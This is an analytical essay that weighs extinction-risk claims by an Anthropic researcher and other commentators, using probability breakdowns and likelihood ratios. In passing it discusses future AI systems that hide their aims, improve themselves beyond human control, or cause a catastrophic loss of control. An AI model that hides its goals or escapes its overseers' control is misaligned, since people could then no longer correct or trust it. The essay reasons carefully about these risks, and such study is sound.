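Hubinger gave no calculation in his reply. He rated the risk from existing models as low, and based his estimate on the missing plan and the possibility that future systems could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. The estimate is a personal judgement, as The Next Web pointed out, and not a measurement or a company forecast.

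For extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence, the estimate can be broken down like this:

risk = chance of superintelligence within ten years × chance that its aims are badly wrong × chance that everyone then dies

Someone who puts these at 60%, 50% and 35% arrives at an overall probability of 10.5%, while someone who puts them at 20%, 20% and 10% arrives at 0.4%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of 3.5 on any one question, but their overall probabilities differ by a factor of 26. A reader who wanted to know why Hubinger is above 10% would learn more from his three numbers than from his overall probability, and could compare each with new evidence.

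He can rate the risk from present models as low and still forecast a high risk, since nearly all the risk he describes comes from systems that don't exist yet. For the same reason, another year of harmless chatbots would be only weak evidence against his forecast. His employer, Anthropic, sells the present models and benefits from the low rating, which weakens the case for trusting it more because it comes from someone so worried.

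Hubinger's job gives him access to safety tests that outsiders haven't seen, but not a track record of predicting extinctions. He had been writing since 2019 about AI systems that hide their aims, long before he could have seen the present ones, and people with such worries are more likely to end up leading an alignment team. Suppose someone in his post would give an estimate above 10% with 90% probability if the risk is high, and with 75% probability if it is low. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a reader who started with a 5% probability that the risk is high should move to about 6%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that the debate was new mainly to the millions of people who discovered it that week, and a reader who already knew that many researchers give such figures should move even less.

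A change of mind can be better evidence. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected gradual progress. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration would cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that he had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week and didn't exempt OpenAI from his criticism. It would help to know what changed his mind. However, he put no number on the risk, and people can lose control of AI without dying.

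In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that journalists barely questioned such claims because they assumed that the people making a technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's complaint is fair here because forecasting extinction requires expertise beyond building AI systems.

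The same goes for reassurances. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance that AI will end the world at 0%, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). Making chips doesn't qualify someone to make this forecast any more than training models does, and a literal zero is harder to defend than 10%. Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who means it literally could not revise the forecast whatever happened. Huang may have meant only that the risk is negligible, which is a respectable position but needs its own argument.

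### How much the missing mechanism matters

Critics kept asking how AI would kill everyone. Coxon mentioned AI agents that might create and use biological weapons, but by the BBC's account he didn't explain how they would do it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, from the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence. Jones also dismisses recursive self-improvement, Hubinger's route to danger, as unsupported by evidence. That goes too far, given how much research the labs have automated, but self-improvement only explains how a system might become powerful, not how people would die.

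The omission doesn't affect the claims about what lab employees believe or whether Anthropic has a plan. It matters more for the extinction forecast, because other experts could check a route if it were described. For a pathogen, biologists could ask who would make it, whether it could reach isolated populations, and what vaccines or quarantine would do. They might find that it would kill a great many people without causing extinction.

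A story shouldn't persuade anyone just by being detailed, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less probable. Coxon could have written a gripping account of the end of the world without giving readers any better reason to expect it.

Coxon's short thread didn't need to repeat the general argument, which others had published in books years earlier. But if a reader relies on those books for the argument, Coxon adds only that one more informed person finds them convincing.

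Forlini's demand for emails, screenshots and specific incidents is a different and stronger complaint. It concerns the companies' conduct, about which an insider could have supplied facts that nobody else had. Without those facts, regulators don't know which practice to stop. But Forlini also suggests that by offering so little proof, Coxon may have made it easier for colleagues to speak up without feeling they had to prove everything.

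### Whether Anthropic has a plan

Hubinger's position adds the most weight to his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He leads the team that would work on such a plan, so he would almost certainly know if there were one. He also made the admission while still employed there, when the company was preparing to sell shares. Suppose someone in his position would publicly say there was no plan 20% of the time if there was none, and 1% of the time if there was one. The likelihood ratio would then be 20, enough to raise a reader's confidence that there was no plan from 50% to 95%.

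Marks similarly thinks, according to Nolan, that existing techniques can "nudge AIs" in a better direction but can't be counted on to align them. His statement isn't fully independent, because he was responding to the same thread and works for the same company, but he too was describing his own field.

Outsiders can check part of this. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and Jack Lindsey's assessment in December that alignment training often generalises poorly is what we would expect if Hubinger was right. The company also had an obvious opportunity to contradict him in its statement of 9 September, which described its tests for dangerous capabilities and called for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases. The statement mentioned no convincing plan, though the company would have had good reason to include one if it had it.

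The word "plan" is open to argument, since Anthropic has research programmes and safety policies that a spokesperson could call a plan. Hubinger evidently meant something that would solve the problem, and by saying "not clearly on track" he left open that the existing research might do so. To contradict him, Anthropic would have to produce a method that existed before September 2026, with reasons to expect it to work on systems smarter than the people checking them, and outside experts would have to find those reasons sound.

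A reader who accepts the admission should raise their estimate of extinction risk only if they had been counting on a plan. The person who arrived at 0.4% might have put the chance of badly wrong aims at 20% because they assumed Anthropic knew what to do. If they double that to 40%, their overall estimate rises to 0.8%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away can accept everything Hubinger wrote about the plan and leave their ten-year estimate almost unchanged.
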